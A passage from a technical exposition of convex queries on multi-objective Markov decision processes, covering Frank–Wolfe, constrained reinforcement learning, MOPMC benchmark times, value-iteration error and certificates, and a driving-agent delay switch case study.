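The two small optimisation problems must also be solved exactly, but errors in them have different effects. If v_in is not exactly the nearest mixture, some known point may have a larger weighted sum. The step can then return that point, so the round makes no progress towards a new face. If v_out satisfies all the half-spaces but its loss is η above the lowest, the search still stops, and the final loss is within ε + η of the best. The test of whether v_in meets the hard bounds is also sensitive to rounding, because the best point often lies exactly on a bound. If the robot's 0.5 incidents are computed as 0.5000001, the test fails. A program therefore needs a small tolerance, and the policy it returns may exceed the hard bound by that much.

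Finally, a point of lowest loss must exist in every round. If the box is unbounded, such a point may not exist for a linear loss such as the delay, or even for a loss that is never negative. For example, e^(−y) approaches zero as y grows but has no minimum. The designer can prevent this for every continuous loss by first minimising and maximising each objective separately, which takes 2m weighted-sum steps. The outer approximation is then bounded from the start, and a continuous loss always has a minimum on a nonempty, closed, bounded set. For the robot, routes A and C give the limits 0 ≤ x ≤ 4 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 4.

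### A limit that does not count faces

The inequalities in the proof also give a limit on the number of rounds that depends on the desired precision rather than on the number of faces. Su and colleagues do not state this limit, but deriving it takes only a few lines.

Scale all directions to Euclidean length 1, and let δ be the distance between v_out and v_in. For any earlier value vector q_i, the weighted sum w_j·q_i is at most w_j·v_in, so

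w_j·(v_out − q_i) ≥ δ.

The half-space from round i gives

w_i·(v_out − q_i) ≤ 0.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives (w_j − w_i)·(v_out − q_i) ≥ δ. If v_out is within Δ of every value vector, the directions w_i and w_j must differ by at least δ/Δ.

As long as the gap between v_in and v_out is at least δ, each new direction is at least δ/Δ away from all the earlier ones. At most 2πΔ/δ such directions fit on a circle. With the robot's starting limits, Δ is at most √32, or about 5.7, so the search needs at most about 3,550 rounds to bring the gap below 0.01. This limit does not depend on how many corners the region has, and it also holds if the boundary is curved.

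It has two weaknesses. First, with m objectives, the number of directions that fit grows like (Δ/δ)^(m−1), which is very large for ten objectives. Second, even when the gap is small, v_in can still exceed the hard bounds, though by less than δ because v_out meets them. Proving that v_in eventually meets the bounds exactly still requires counting faces.

### The Frank–Wolfe algorithm

In 1956, Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a method that also needs only weighted-sum steps. Its speed does not depend on the number of faces or objectives. It minimises a smooth convex loss over a region without hard bounds by repeating three steps, starting from some value vector x₀.

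1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point x_k.
2. Use the gradient as weights, and find a policy that minimises the weighted sum. Let v_k be its value vector.
3. Move to x_{k+1} = (1 − γ)x_k + γv_k, with γ = 2/(k + 2).

Every x_k is a mixture of value vectors, so a mixed policy achieves it. Pokutta (2023), in *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm*, proves that after k steps

ℓ(x_k) − ℓ* ≤ 2LD²/(k + 2),

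where ℓ* is the lowest achievable loss and D is the largest distance between two points of the region. The constant L limits how fast the gradient changes: the gradients at two points differ by at most L times their distance.

The proof needs one inequality for each step. Because the gradient changes slowly, a step of size γ changes the loss by at most

γ∇ℓ(x_k)·(v_k − x_k) + γ²LD²/2.

By the choice of v_k, the inner product is no larger than it would be with the best point in place of v_k. By convexity, it is then at most −h_k, where h_k is the current excess loss. So

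h_{k+1} ≤ (1 − γ)h_k + γ²LD²/2.

If h_k ≤ 2LD²/(k + 2), then substituting γ = 2/(k + 2) gives h_{k+1} ≤ 2LD²(k + 1)/(k + 2)². Since (k + 1)(k + 3) < (k + 2)², the right-hand side is at most 2LD²/(k + 3), so the bound also holds at step k + 1.

For the robot with a squared-distance loss, L = 2. The longest distance is from A to C, so D² = 32, and the bound is 128/(k + 2). The bound reaches 0.01 after 12,798 steps.

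The designer doesn't need to compute this number in advance. Each step also yields ∇ℓ(x_k)·(x_k − v_k), which is never smaller than the excess loss, so the designer can stop when it falls below the tolerance. Pokutta gives an upper bound of 6.75LD²/(k + 2) on the smallest such value so far. For the robot, this guarantees that the query stops after at most 43,198 steps with a tolerance of 0.01.

A short run shows why the method can be slow. Let the target be no incidents and 3 minutes, for which the best point is (0.3, 3.1) with a loss of 0.1. Starting from B, the method selects routes C, A, C, C, C and B in its first six steps and reaches about (0.67, 2.76), with a loss of 0.50. The second step moved two thirds of the way towards A, because C is too slow and the gradient at C has no incident component. Later steps only shrink A's weight, so the mixture still takes this dangerous route in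 almost 10 per cent of missions. Starting with equal weights, the convex query finds the exact answer to the same problem in three rounds, because it recomputes the whole mixture each round.

The fully corrective variant of Frank–Wolfe, which is common, does this too. After each step it minimises the loss over all mixtures of the value vectors found so far. It keeps the basic method's guarantee because each step lowers the loss at least as much as the bound requires. It also ends after finitely many steps, since each step either finds a new corner or shows that the current point is optimal. For the robot, it reaches (0.3, 3.1) as soon as it has found B and C.

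No method that accesses the region only through weighted-sum steps can have a much better general guarantee. Pokutta proves this with an example, restated here for a robot. Suppose the robot has 100 routes, each along a different road, and 100 objectives, the probabilities of using each road. The loss is the sum of the squares of these probabilities. It is smallest, at 0.01, when the robot uses all the roads equally. Each weighted-sum step finds at most one new route, and a mixture of t routes has a loss of at least 1/t. Getting within 0.01 of the optimum therefore takes at least 50 routes. This lower bound applies to both the convex query and Frank–Wolfe. For this example, Frank–Wolfe is guaranteed to get that close within 798 steps.

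The example does not apply to longer runs, because after 100 steps a method may know every route. It therefore does not rule out much faster methods for problems with two or three objectives.

Frank–Wolfe also tolerates inexact solvers better. According to *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022), the basic algorithm can use a solver that is optimal only up to an additive error, with little effect on its speed. Its analysis tracks the loss, and a small solver error adds only a small amount to that loss. By contrast, reaching a new face either happens or doesn't, and even a tiny error can prevent it.

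### Hard bounds as penalties

Frank–Wolfe's main limitation for safety problems is that it cannot handle hard bounds directly. It could search only the part of the region within the bounds, but minimising a weighted sum there is a numerical query, which takes several ordinary weighted-sum steps.

A designer can instead turn the bounds into a penalty. The squared distance from a point x to the box of hard bounds is

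d(x)² = Σ_i [max(0, x_i − u_i)² + max(0, l_i − x_i)²].

The function d(x)² is convex and smooth, with smoothness constant L = 2. It is zero for points within the bounds and positive for all others. Frank–Wolfe can therefore minimise ℓ(x) + βd(x)² over the whole achievable region, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

The result usually breaks the bounds slightly. Suppose the robot's loss is its delay, so that the best permitted point is (0.5, 2.5). On the edge from B to C the delay is 4 − 3x, and the task is to minimise

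4 − 3x + β(x − 0.5)²

for x above 0.5. The minimum is at x = 0.5 + 3/(2β). With β = 150 this is 0.51 incidents, which exceeds the hard bound by 0.01. A little above the bound, the penalty grows more slowly than the 3 minutes that the robot saves per incident, so the minimum never lies exactly at the bound.

A stronger penalty reduces the violation but slows the search. With β = 150, the penalised loss has L = 300, and Frank–Wolfe needs up to 1.9 million steps to guarantee an error of 0.01. That error guarantees only that the policy's delay is at most 2.51 minutes and that it exceeds the bound by at most 0.023 incidents. If its computations are exact, the convex query returns a point that meets the bound.

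The designer can compensate by setting a stricter limit. If the penalty starts at 0.49 incidents, the exact minimum for β = 150 is at 0.5, so the policy meets the original bound. This requires a policy with fewer incidents than the bound allows and an estimate of how large the violation will be. For every 0.01 incidents of unnecessary margin, the robot loses 0.03 minutes per mission.

### Games between weights and policies

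In 2004, the machine learning researchers Abbeel and Ng used a similar method for a different problem, in which a controller learns from an expert's behaviour without knowing the expert's reward. They record the expert's expected totals for a list of features and look for a mixed policy with nearly the same totals. In each round, they subtract the totals of the nearest known mixture from the expert's totals and use the differences as the weights for the next ordinary MDP. The convex query chooses its directions in the same way, except that its target moves.

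*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) replaces the expert's totals with any convex target set, such as a box of hard bounds. It treats the search as a game. One player chooses weights that make the current policies look as far from the set as possible, and the other replies with the best policy for those weights. The first player adjusts the weights by gradient steps. Its regret is how far its choices fall short of the best fixed weights in hindsight. After T rounds, this regret is at most a constant times √T.

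The mixed policy picks one of the T policies with equal probability. The distance from its value vector to the target set exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most regret/T, plus allowances for any errors in the solver and in the estimated totals. If the bounds are achievable, the violation therefore shrinks like 1/√T, but the method does not guarantee that it ever reaches zero. To optimise an objective within the bounds, Miryoosefi and colleagues suggest a binary search over the objective's value, solving a feasibility problem at each stage.

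*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* extends the game to any convex loss by writing it as a maximum of linear functions:

ℓ(x) = max_λ [λ·x − ℓ*(λ)],

where ℓ*(λ) is the largest value of λ·x − ℓ(x) over all x. For fixed weights λ, finding the best policy is an ordinary MDP. The average of the policies has an excess loss no greater than the sum of the two players' average regrets, which is of order 1/√K after K rounds for standard choices of the players.

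Several earlier methods are special cases of this scheme. If the first player always chooses the weights that would have been best so far, those weights are the gradient of the loss at the average of the earlier points. If the second player also always replies with the best policy for those weights, the game becomes Frank–Wolfe with steps of size 1/k. Constrained MDPs fit the scheme too, with weights that act as penalties for breaking the bounds.

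### Learning with convex losses and hard bounds

In these games, averaging is harmless if the controller draws one policy at random and follows it, as the robot does with B and C. Averaging is less useful when the policy is a neural network and the designer wants to deploy only the last version. The average violation can also be low even when the policies alternate between too dangerous and too cautious. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, raise both objections to the guarantees that Ying and colleagues proved in 2025 for convex losses with convex constraints.

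Wolf and colleagues use a squared penalty to get a guarantee for the last policy. They want a controller to visit states and actions as evenly as possible within a safety limit. With a penalty strength of order 1/ε, both the error in this objective and the expected violation of the limit are at most ε after about 1/ε² updates, up to logarithmic factors. This takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ simulated runs, a number they consider large and expect can be reduced.

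In the last 1,000 rounds of training in a grid world, the penalty method's policies kept the violation to at most 0.01 in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for Ying and colleagues' algorithm, which oscillated around the limit. Raising the penalty strength from 0.005 to 100 lengthened training from 2,200 to 10,000 rounds, but the final objective hardly changed once the penalty was strong enough to enforce the limit.

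*Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (Xu, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) proves faster rates for the simpler case of linear objectives and constraints. After T steps, both the error and the constraint violation are of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. This requires knowing the mixing time, which measures how long the starting state continues to affect the system. If the mixing time is unknown, the rate is slightly worse and holds only for sufficiently long runs.

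All these methods may violate the bounds while they are learning. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm that, with high probability, keeps every policy it runs within the bounds on expected cost. It combines optimistic estimates of the rewards with pessimistic estimates of the costs. The designer must supply one policy that meets the bounds by a margin, and that policy's costs. For the robot, that policy could be route C, which has no incidents.

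The algorithm minimises a particular convex loss, a smoothed version of the largest weighted shortfall from the best value that each objective can reach within the bounds:

μ log Σ_i exp(λ_i(V_i* + ι − V_i)/μ).

V_i is the policy's expected total for objective i, V_i* is the best permitted total, λ_i is the objective's importance weight, and ι is a small positive constant. As μ approaches zero, the formula approaches the largest weighted shortfall. A designer can reach every best trade-off within the bounds by varying the weights, including points partway along an edge, which a weighted sum cannot single out.

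After T episodes, the excess loss is of order 1/√T. A second version explores before the designer has chosen any weights, then computes a policy for each choice of weights without further experiments. With K rounds of computation, its excess loss is of order 1/√T + 1/√K. If the designer knows a safe policy but not its costs, the algorithm can estimate those costs without breaking the bounds. If the designer knows no safe policy, the algorithm must first find one, and its total violation of the bounds stays below a constant however long it learns.

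## Running times and numerical error

The termination proof gives no useful limit on the number of rounds for a large model, so only experiments can show how long a convex query takes. Su and colleagues measured this with their own program, MOPMC. The proof also assumes exact value vectors, but value iteration only approximates them. Small errors matter most when the best policy lies exactly on a hard bound, as the robot's best policy does.

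### How MOPMC works

MOPMC (Multi-Objective Probabilistic Model Checker) is written in C++ and CUDA, a platform for programming graphics processors. The designer describes the MDP in PRISM's modelling language, and the model checker Storm turns it into lists of states and transitions. MOPMC then answers achievability or convex queries. If the objectives are total rewards, it can also export the policy it finds.

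A graphics processor applies the same operation to many numbers at once, which suits value iteration because each round updates every state by the same formula. MOPMC runs both parts of the weighted-sum step (policy iteration and value iteration) on the graphics processor and evaluates the objectives in parallel.

### Running times

Su and colleagues used a computer with an Intel i9-12900 processor and a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, and stopped any query that reached 1,000 seconds. They tested three families of models: one that describes a driving agent and grows with the number of timesteps; one that allows up to 100 objectives; and the team formation protocol from the 2012 benchmarks. The table gives some of their times for achievability queries, in seconds.

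| Model | Storm | PRISM | MOPMC, graphics processor | MOPMC, ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 19,317 states | 0.23 | 1.32 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Driving, 480,197 states | 3.91 | 13.20 | 2.73 | 5.08 |
| Driving, 1,920,297 states | 20.93 | 95.87 | 16.17 | 40.37 |
| Many objectives, 9 | 150.78 | 2.74 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Many objectives, 10 | timeout | 3.02 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Many objectives, 100 | timeout | 49.72 | 2.21 | 7.82 |
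| Team formation, 907,993 states, 2 objectives | 5.60 | timeout | 5.38 | 5.19 |
| Team formation, 907,993 states, 10 objectives | timeout | timeout | 12.76 | 16.00 |

On the largest driving model, MOPMC running on the graphics processor is only about a quarter faster than Storm. Without the graphics processor, it takes almost twice as long as Storm.

The difference is much greater with many objectives. In the second family, Storm's time rises from 0.81 seconds for six objectives to 150.78 seconds for nine, almost a factor of six for each extra objective. This is probably because Storm computes all the sides of the inner approximation, and the number of sides can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. Other factors matter too, since Storm takes only 0.20 seconds for ten objectives on a team formation model with 12,475 states.

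PRISM's timeout on the large team formation model is surprising, because in the 2012 benchmarks it answered a numerical query on a model of the same size in under 6 seconds. The queries may differ, and the newer times may include building the model. The table therefore compares whole programs and is weak evidence about which search algorithm is faster.

Storm and PRISM don't support convex queries, so Su and colleagues could only compare MOPMC's two versions with each other. The next table gives times in seconds and numbers of rounds.

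| Model | Graphics processor | Rounds | Ordinary processor | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 19,317 states | 0.68 | 42 | 1.00 | 40 |
| Driving, 172,957 states | 3.93 | 33 | 100 | 200 |
| Driving, 691,417 states | 122.60 | 200 | 122.50 | 21 |
| Driving, 1,920,297 states | 92.32 | 30 | 740.68 | 26 |
| Many objectives, 100 | 26.49 | 200 | 103.39 | 194 |
| Team formation, 12,475 states, 2 objectives | 0.45 | 16 | 0.12 | 16 |
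| Team formation, 907,993 states, 10 objectives | 14.16 | 60 | 46.13 | 130 |

On the largest driving model, a round takes about 3 seconds with the graphics processor and 28 without it. The convex query takes 92 seconds on the same model, almost six times as long as the achievability query, but this is still practical for a model with nearly two million states. On the smallest team formation model, the graphics processor is slower for every number of objectives tested, probably because starting it and copying the data take longer than the computation.

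The experiments show that the convex query algorithm can handle large models. They don't compare it with other ways to minimise a convex loss, such as Frank–Wolfe or the single convex program over visit counts, so another method might be faster.

### Queries that reach the round limit

MOPMC stops a convex query after 200 rounds even if the search hasn't finished, and 7 of the 64 benchmark runs reached this limit. The theorem guarantees a result only if the algorithm stops by itself, so at the limit v_in may still break a hard bound, or its loss may be far from the best. Su and colleagues don't report how large the remaining gaps were.

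An unfinished search can still be useful, because the designer can compare the lower bound at v_out with the loss of the best known mixture that meets the hard bounds. If the robot's search stopped after two rounds, the designer would already have the optimal policy but would know only that its loss is at most 4 above the minimum.

The two versions of the program also take different numbers of rounds. On the driving model with 172,957 states, the graphics processor takes 33 rounds, while the ordinary processor reaches the limit of 200. On the model with 691,417 states, the graphics processor reaches the limit and the ordinary processor takes 21 rounds. With exact arithmetic and the same rule for breaking ties, both versions would take the same steps.

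Rounding probably explains much of the difference. A graphics processor adds numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits and can affect which of two tied policies the search finds. The effect is strongest near the end of a query, when v_out and v_in are almost equal. Most of the difference between them may then be numerical error, and the search continues in a nearly random direction. Su and colleagues plan to develop termination conditions that adapt to the query.

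### Why value iteration can stop too early

Value iteration usually stops when no estimate changes by more than some tolerance in a round. This does not bound the remaining error, because many tiny changes may still follow. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, give a small MDP in which the largest probability of reaching a goal is 0.75. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, both PRISM and Storm returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the tolerance. Reducing the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497.

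The same can happen to the robot. Suppose its model divides time into milliseconds, and route B leads to a crossing where the robot waits for one minute on average. In each step it leaves the crossing with probability 1/60,000, and an incident can happen only as it leaves. After n rounds, value iteration estimates the number of incidents per 100 missions on route B as

1 − (59,999/60,000)ⁿ.

The true value is 1. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the iteration stops after about 169,000 rounds with an estimate of 0.94. Each change is only one part in 60,000 smaller than the one before, so the remaining error is about 60,000 times the last change. The estimated delay is also 0.94 minutes instead of 1.

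The result can also depend on the units. If the designer measures incidents as a probability per mission, the true value is 0.01 and the first change at the crossing is below 10⁻⁶. The iteration then stops almost at once, with a risk estimate of practically zero. Testing the relative change avoids this dependence, but the estimate is still about 6 per cent too low.

The driving models don't have this problem, because a counter ends every run after a fixed number of timesteps. Value iteration can therefore follow each run to its end, and only rounding errors remain.

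### How errors mislead the convex query

Suppose the search uses the value vector (0.94, 0.94) for route B and the correct vector (0, 4) for route C. With the loss x² + y² and the bound of 0.5 incidents, it returns a policy that sends the robot along B in 53.2 per cent of missions. Under the computed vectors, this policy has exactly 0.5 incidents and a delay of 2.37 minutes. The true values are 0.532 incidents and 2.40 minutes, so the policy exceeds the hard bound by 6 per cent.

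The algorithm's final test doesn't detect this, because it compares v_in with v_out and both depend on the wrong vector. A smaller ε wouldn't help either, since ε limits only the difference between the two computed losses.

Such errors are especially likely to break a bound when the best policy lies on it, as it always does when a hard bound affects the answer. Any underestimate of the incidents then allows too many of them. If the best policy had only 0.3 incidents, an error of 6 per cent would still leave it well within the bound.

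Errors can also make a half-space exclude achievable points. Suppose the designer requires safe arrival with probability at least 0.995, and route C includes a crossing where the robot waits four minutes on average, so it leaves with probability 1/240,000 in each millisecond. Suppose also that value iteration stops when its estimate of the probability of safe arrival is 0.76. If the search maximises this probability and finds route C, the new half-space limits it to 0.76 for every policy. The algorithm then returns "infeasible", although the robot always arrives safely on route C.

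Value iteration started from zero underestimates totals that count only non-negative rewards. This makes policies look better than they are when the search minimises such a total, and can make the half-space too tight when the search maximises it. A convex query can use directions of either kind, so both errors can occur in the same run.

### Certified lower and upper bounds

Interval iteration solves the stopping problem by computing a second sequence of estimates that approaches the true value from above. For probabilities, the lower estimates start at 0 and the upper ones at 1. The true value always lies between them, so the iteration can stop when they are close enough. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), two groups independently discovered this stopping rule for reachability.

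Interval iteration first replaces each loop in which a policy can stay forever with a single state, because otherwise the upper estimates may never fall below 1. For expected totals, it also needs a finite upper bound to start from, which a graph algorithm can derive from limits on the expected number of visits to each state. The method can be slow. In Quatmann and Katoen's small example, PRISM and Storm needed about 300,000 rounds to guarantee an error below 10⁻⁶.

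Sound value iteration, Quatmann and Katoen's alternative, makes better use of each round. For a fixed policy, let g(s) be the probability of reaching the goal from state s within k steps, and let u(s) be the probability that the outcome is still undecided after k steps. The true probability from s is then at least

g(s) + u(s) · min_t g(t)/(1 − u(t))

and at most the same expression with the maximum instead of the minimum, where t ranges over all undecided states. The fraction is the share of the runs decided so far that reached the goal. The formula uses the smallest and largest such shares to bound what the undecided runs will do.

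For the robot waiting at the crossing on route B, the "goal" is an incident. After one step, g = 0.01/60,000 and u = 59,999/60,000, so the fraction g/(1 − u) is 0.01. The crossing is the only undecided state, so both bounds equal 0.01 and one round gives the exact answer. Ordinary value iteration had not reached it after 169,000 rounds. In larger models the fraction differs between states, so the bounds take longer to meet. Quatmann and Katoen report an average speed-up of about 20 per cent over interval iteration on a large set of benchmarks.

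Optimistic value iteration guesses the upper bound. As *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration* (2023) explains, it first computes lower estimates in the usual way and adds a small amount to each. If one more round of value iteration would raise none of these guesses, they are valid upper bounds. At the crossing, a guess u for the incidents per 100 missions passes this test if

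1/60,000 + (59,999/60,000)u ≤ u,

which is true exactly when u is at least 1. A guess just above 0.94 therefore fails, and the algorithm continues with more precise lower estimates.

A convex query has to use the correct bound for each calculation. To test a limit on incidents, it should use the upper bound on each policy's incidents. For a half-space, it needs an upper bound on the best weighted sum that any policy can achieve. If the upper bound on route B's incidents is 1.000001 per 100 missions, the robot can take B in 49.99995 per cent of missions and be certain to meet the limit of 0.5. This raises the average delay by less than a tenth of a millisecond.

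With limits of exactly 0.5 incidents and 2.5 minutes, only one achievable value vector is acceptable for the robot. Unless the computed lower and upper bounds coincide, the designer can't use them to confirm that a policy meets both limits or to prove that none does. The designer then has to compute with exact fractions or relax one limit slightly.

### Rounding errors and verified checkers

Lower and upper bounds can also be wrong if the computer rounds each result to the nearest number it can store. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates finding the bounds from checking them. Storm may find the bounds using rounded numbers, but the checker uses exact fractions.

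To check an upper bound on the largest probability of reaching a goal, the checker applies one round of value iteration and confirms that no entry increases. For a lower bound, confirming that no entry decreases is not enough. A state where the robot can wait forever would pass that test with any value, because waiting preserves the state's current estimate. The certificate therefore also gives each state's distance from the goal, to show that the claimed probability comes from runs that reach it.

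Ordinary interval iteration often failed these exact tests because of rounding. Chatterjee and colleagues propose two remedies. The first always rounds lower estimates down and upper estimates up. The second moves each estimate only part of the way to its new value, which prevents rounding errors from reversing the direction of the sequence. Both can slow convergence. Alternatively, policy iteration with exact fractions always gives valid certificates.

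With exact policy iteration or their best version of interval iteration, Chatterjee and colleagues solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances within 15 minutes each. Certification usually multiplied the running time by at most 2 for exact policy iteration and by 1.5 to 4 for interval iteration. Certification usually finished within a minute for models with up to 100,000 states and usually ran out of time for models with more than ten million.

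They also wrote a separate checker and proved it correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The checker usually takes less than 30 seconds on models with up to about a million states. The proof doesn't cover the step that translates the designer's description into an MDP, so an error there could still give a correct certificate for the wrong model.

### Certificates for several objectives

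These fixed-point certificates cover one objective at a time. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* provides certificates for an entire achievability query. The certificate for a positive answer consists of expected visit counts that satisfy the flow conditions and the bounds, while the one for a negative answer consists of weights and state values like those for the robot's infeasible query. They are called Farkas certificates because, by Farkas' lemma, exactly one of the two kinds exists for any query.

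Certificates are easy to check, as the robot at the crossing shows. Suppose the solver's output is that taking B in half of all missions meets the limit of 0.5 incidents per 100 missions. The certificate lists 30,000 expected steps at the crossing per mission. The robot leaves on one step in 60,000, so it departs 0.5 times per mission, which matches the arrivals. Each departure per mission adds one incident per 100 missions, so the total is exactly 0.5. If the robot took B in 53.2 per cent of missions, it would spend about 31,900 steps at the crossing, and the same calculation would give 0.532 incidents, so the check would fail.

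In models where no run can stay in a loop forever, the conditions allow some rounding error. For upper limits, the counts may be slightly larger than the flow equations require, since extra visits only overstate the totals. But the overstated totals must still stay within the limit, so a policy exactly on the bound needs exact counts.

The 2024 paper tests a prototype that computes certificates by linear programming. The test models have up to about 15,000 states and include network protocols, dining philosophers and a sensor network. Solving the linear program took less than 2 seconds on average for every model, but building it took up to 72 seconds, mainly because part of the prototype is written in Python. Storm answered most of the same queries in under 0.1 seconds, but without certificates. If the answer isn't known in advance, the solver may have to solve two linear programs, one for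 each possible certificate.

A certificate can also identify a small part of the model that is enough to prove that a suitable policy exists, because states with zero visit counts can be left out. For a network protocol with 14,727 states, the prototype found such a part with 0.6 per cent of the states. Finding the smallest part is much harder, and the program often reached its five-minute limit.

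For the largest models, certificates have to come from weighted-sum searches instead. When the answer is "no", the search already provides the necessary weights and state values. When the answer is "yes", the 2012 algorithm produces value vectors but not the visit counts, so Baier and colleagues add a final step that constructs a suitable policy and computes its expected visits. Their certificates also cover goals about infinite runs, but those certificates can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

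### Checking a convex query

Both papers on Farkas certificates cover achievability but not convex losses. For the robot, a few more inequalities are enough to check that an answer is optimal.

The visit counts prove that the policy with value vector (0.5, 2.5) exists and meets the hard bound. The state values, 4 at the start and at the crossing, prove that every policy satisfies 3x + y ≥ 4. Together with x ≤ 0.5, the half-space gives

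x + 5y = 5(3x + y) − 14x ≥ 20 − 7 = 13.

The loss x² + y² is convex, so it is never below its tangent plane at (0.5, 2.5). Therefore

x² + y² ≥ x + 5y − 6.5 ≥ 6.5.

The proposed policy has a loss of exactly 6.5, so no policy within the bound has a lower one.

The same method works for any convex loss with a gradient. The checker takes the tangent plane to the loss at v_in and uses the half-spaces and hard bounds to find a lower limit on the plane's height. This limit is a valid lower bound on the best loss even if v_in isn't optimal. MOPMC could therefore return a certified policy and a certified gap even when a query reaches 200 rounds, as long as it has found a mixture that meets the hard bounds.

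## A driving agent with delays: the method applied

Su and colleagues developed the convex query to design a switch for a self-driving car. A learned agent drives the car, but it sometimes acts late because sensing, communication or computation takes longer than usual. The switch can then hand control to a simpler, rule-based controller. The designer has to decide how long the switch should wait and which controller should take over.

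### How delay harms the agent

The agent learned to drive in HighwayEnv, a highway simulator, with deep deterministic policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. During training, the simulated traffic stood still while the agent computed. For the tests, Su and colleagues changed the simulator so that traffic keeps moving between the agent's observation and its action. The agent decides once per second, so a delay of 0.1 seconds is a tenth of the interval between decisions.

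They recorded three safety measures. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit another vehicle if neither changed its motion. Headway is the time gap to the vehicle in front. A lane departure means the car is out of its lane. The next table shows the effect of a fixed delay. For time to collision, it gives the 10th percentile, which separates the most dangerous tenth of the measurements from the rest.

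| Fixed delay (s) | Time to collision, 10th percentile (s) | Median headway (s) | Lane-departure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.0 | 4.84 | 0.0001 |
| 0.10 | 25.0 | 4.09 | 0.0001 |
| 0.15 | 20.7 | 4.21 | 0.0328 |
| 0.20 | 16.9 | 4.63 | 0.2316 |
| 0.30 | 11.7 | 4.74 | 0.5416 |
| 0.50 | 9.3 | 5.03 | 0.6308 |

Random delays become harmful at a lower average than fixed delays do. A fixed delay of 0.05 seconds leaves the 10th percentile of the time to collision almost unchanged, at 27.8 seconds. A random delay with the same average lowers it to 18.9 seconds, presumably because some of the delays are much longer.

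### From a timed switch to an MDP

Su and colleagues first describe the switch as a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks. At the start of a cycle, the switch picks a setting made up of a waiting time and a rule-based controller. If the observation arrives within the waiting time, the learned agent acts. Otherwise the rule-based controller takes over. It keeps control until a minimum number of consecutive steps have passed and an exit condition, which may depend on the road, holds. Two waiting times (0.1 and 0.2 seconds) and two controllers give four settings, C1 to C4.

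An MDP has no clocks, so the conversion has to replace every condition that mentions one. It distinguishes choice states, where the designer decides what happens next, from branching states, where the delay or the traffic determines it. Each option in a choice state becomes an action of the MDP. In a branching state, a probability replaces a condition such as "the delay is less than 0.1 seconds". The standard interpretation of a timed automaton has infinitely many states because it records exact clock values. The converted model is finite, but it includes only the probability that an observation is late, not how late it is.

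Each of the four settings needs five probabilities, 20 in total: that the rule-based controller takes over, that it can hand control back, that the headway is short, that the time to collision is short, and that the car is in its lane. The four takeover probabilities come from an assumed distribution of delays, approximately exponential with a mean of 0.2 seconds. If it were exactly exponential, the delay would exceed 0.1 seconds with probability e^(−0.5), about 61 per cent, and 0.2 seconds with probability e^(−1), about 37 per cent. The other 16 probabilities are frequencies observed in the simulator.

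The published model runs for 40 steps, and a policy can choose a different setting each time control returns to the switch. Four rewards turn the objectives into expected totals:

- Controller cost is 1/40 for each action of the learned agent and 2/40 for each action of a rule-based controller.
- A step with a time to collision of at most 14.46 seconds counts 1/40.
- A step with a headway of at most 3.97 seconds counts 1/40.
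- A step out of lane counts 1/40.

The last three totals are therefore the expected shares of steps with each problem. The two time thresholds are the 10th percentile and the median for the agent without a switch at an average delay of 0.2 seconds, so the corresponding shares for that agent would be 0.1 and 0.5. The controller cost equals 1 plus the share of steps in which a rule-based controller acts.

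### What the queries found

Su and colleagues report each result as a difference from the lowest value any policy attains. Adding these differences to the minima gives the following figures.

| Policy or limits | Controller cost | Short time to collision | Short headway | Lane departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: controller 1 after 0.1 s | 1.8485 | 0.0677 | 0.3159 | 0.1643 |
| C2: controller 2 after 0.1 s | 1.9328 | 0.0310 | 0.1857 | 0.1750 |
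| C3: controller 1 after 0.2 s | 1.8893 | 0.0663 | 0.3132 | 0.1639 |
| C4: controller 2 after 0.2 s | 1.9336 | 0.0308 | 0.1906 | 0.1750 |
| Uniform mix of C1 to C4 | 1.9116 | 0.0481 | 0.2476 | 0.1698 |
| First set of limits (achievable) | 2.0 | 0.040 | 0.23 | 0.174 |
| Second set of limits (not achievable) | 1.9 | 0.035 | 0.22 | 0.169 |
| Result of the convex query | 1.9000 | 0.0400 | 0.2189 | 0.1723 |

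Controller 2 keeps a greater distance from other vehicles, while controller 1 is slightly better at staying in lane and costs less.

The cost limit of 2.0 in the first achievability query excludes nothing, because the cost can never exceed 2. The second query fails even without its cost limit, as one inequality shows. In the published model, the chance of a short time to collision or a lane departure in any step depends only on the current setting. Each policy's shares are therefore weighted averages of the shares for C1 to C4. If x is the share of steps with a short time to collision and z the share out of lane, all four settings satisfy

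x + 3.2z ≥ 0.590,

and so does every policy. The second set of limits allows at most 0.035 + 3.2 × 0.169 = 0.576.

The convex query then finds the achievable point closest to the second set of limits, with mean squared error as the loss. The result meets the limits on cost and headway but misses the limit on short times to collision by 0.005 and the one on lane departures by 0.003. Cost and headway vary much more between settings than lane departure does, so they influence this loss most.

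The paper gives two values for the share of short times to collision at this point. The table implies 0.0308 + 0.0092 = 0.0400, but the text gives 0.0377, with a lane-departure share of 0.1720. By the inequality, the text must be wrong, because 0.0377 + 3.2 × 0.1720 is 0.588, lower than any policy can achieve. The table's pair gives 0.591. When Su and colleagues ran the policy in the simulator, the share of short times to collision was 0.0402, which also agrees with the table.

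The headway figures contain a smaller error. The reported minimum is 0.1839, but no weighted average of the four settings can be below 0.1857, the value for C2.

### The switch in simulation

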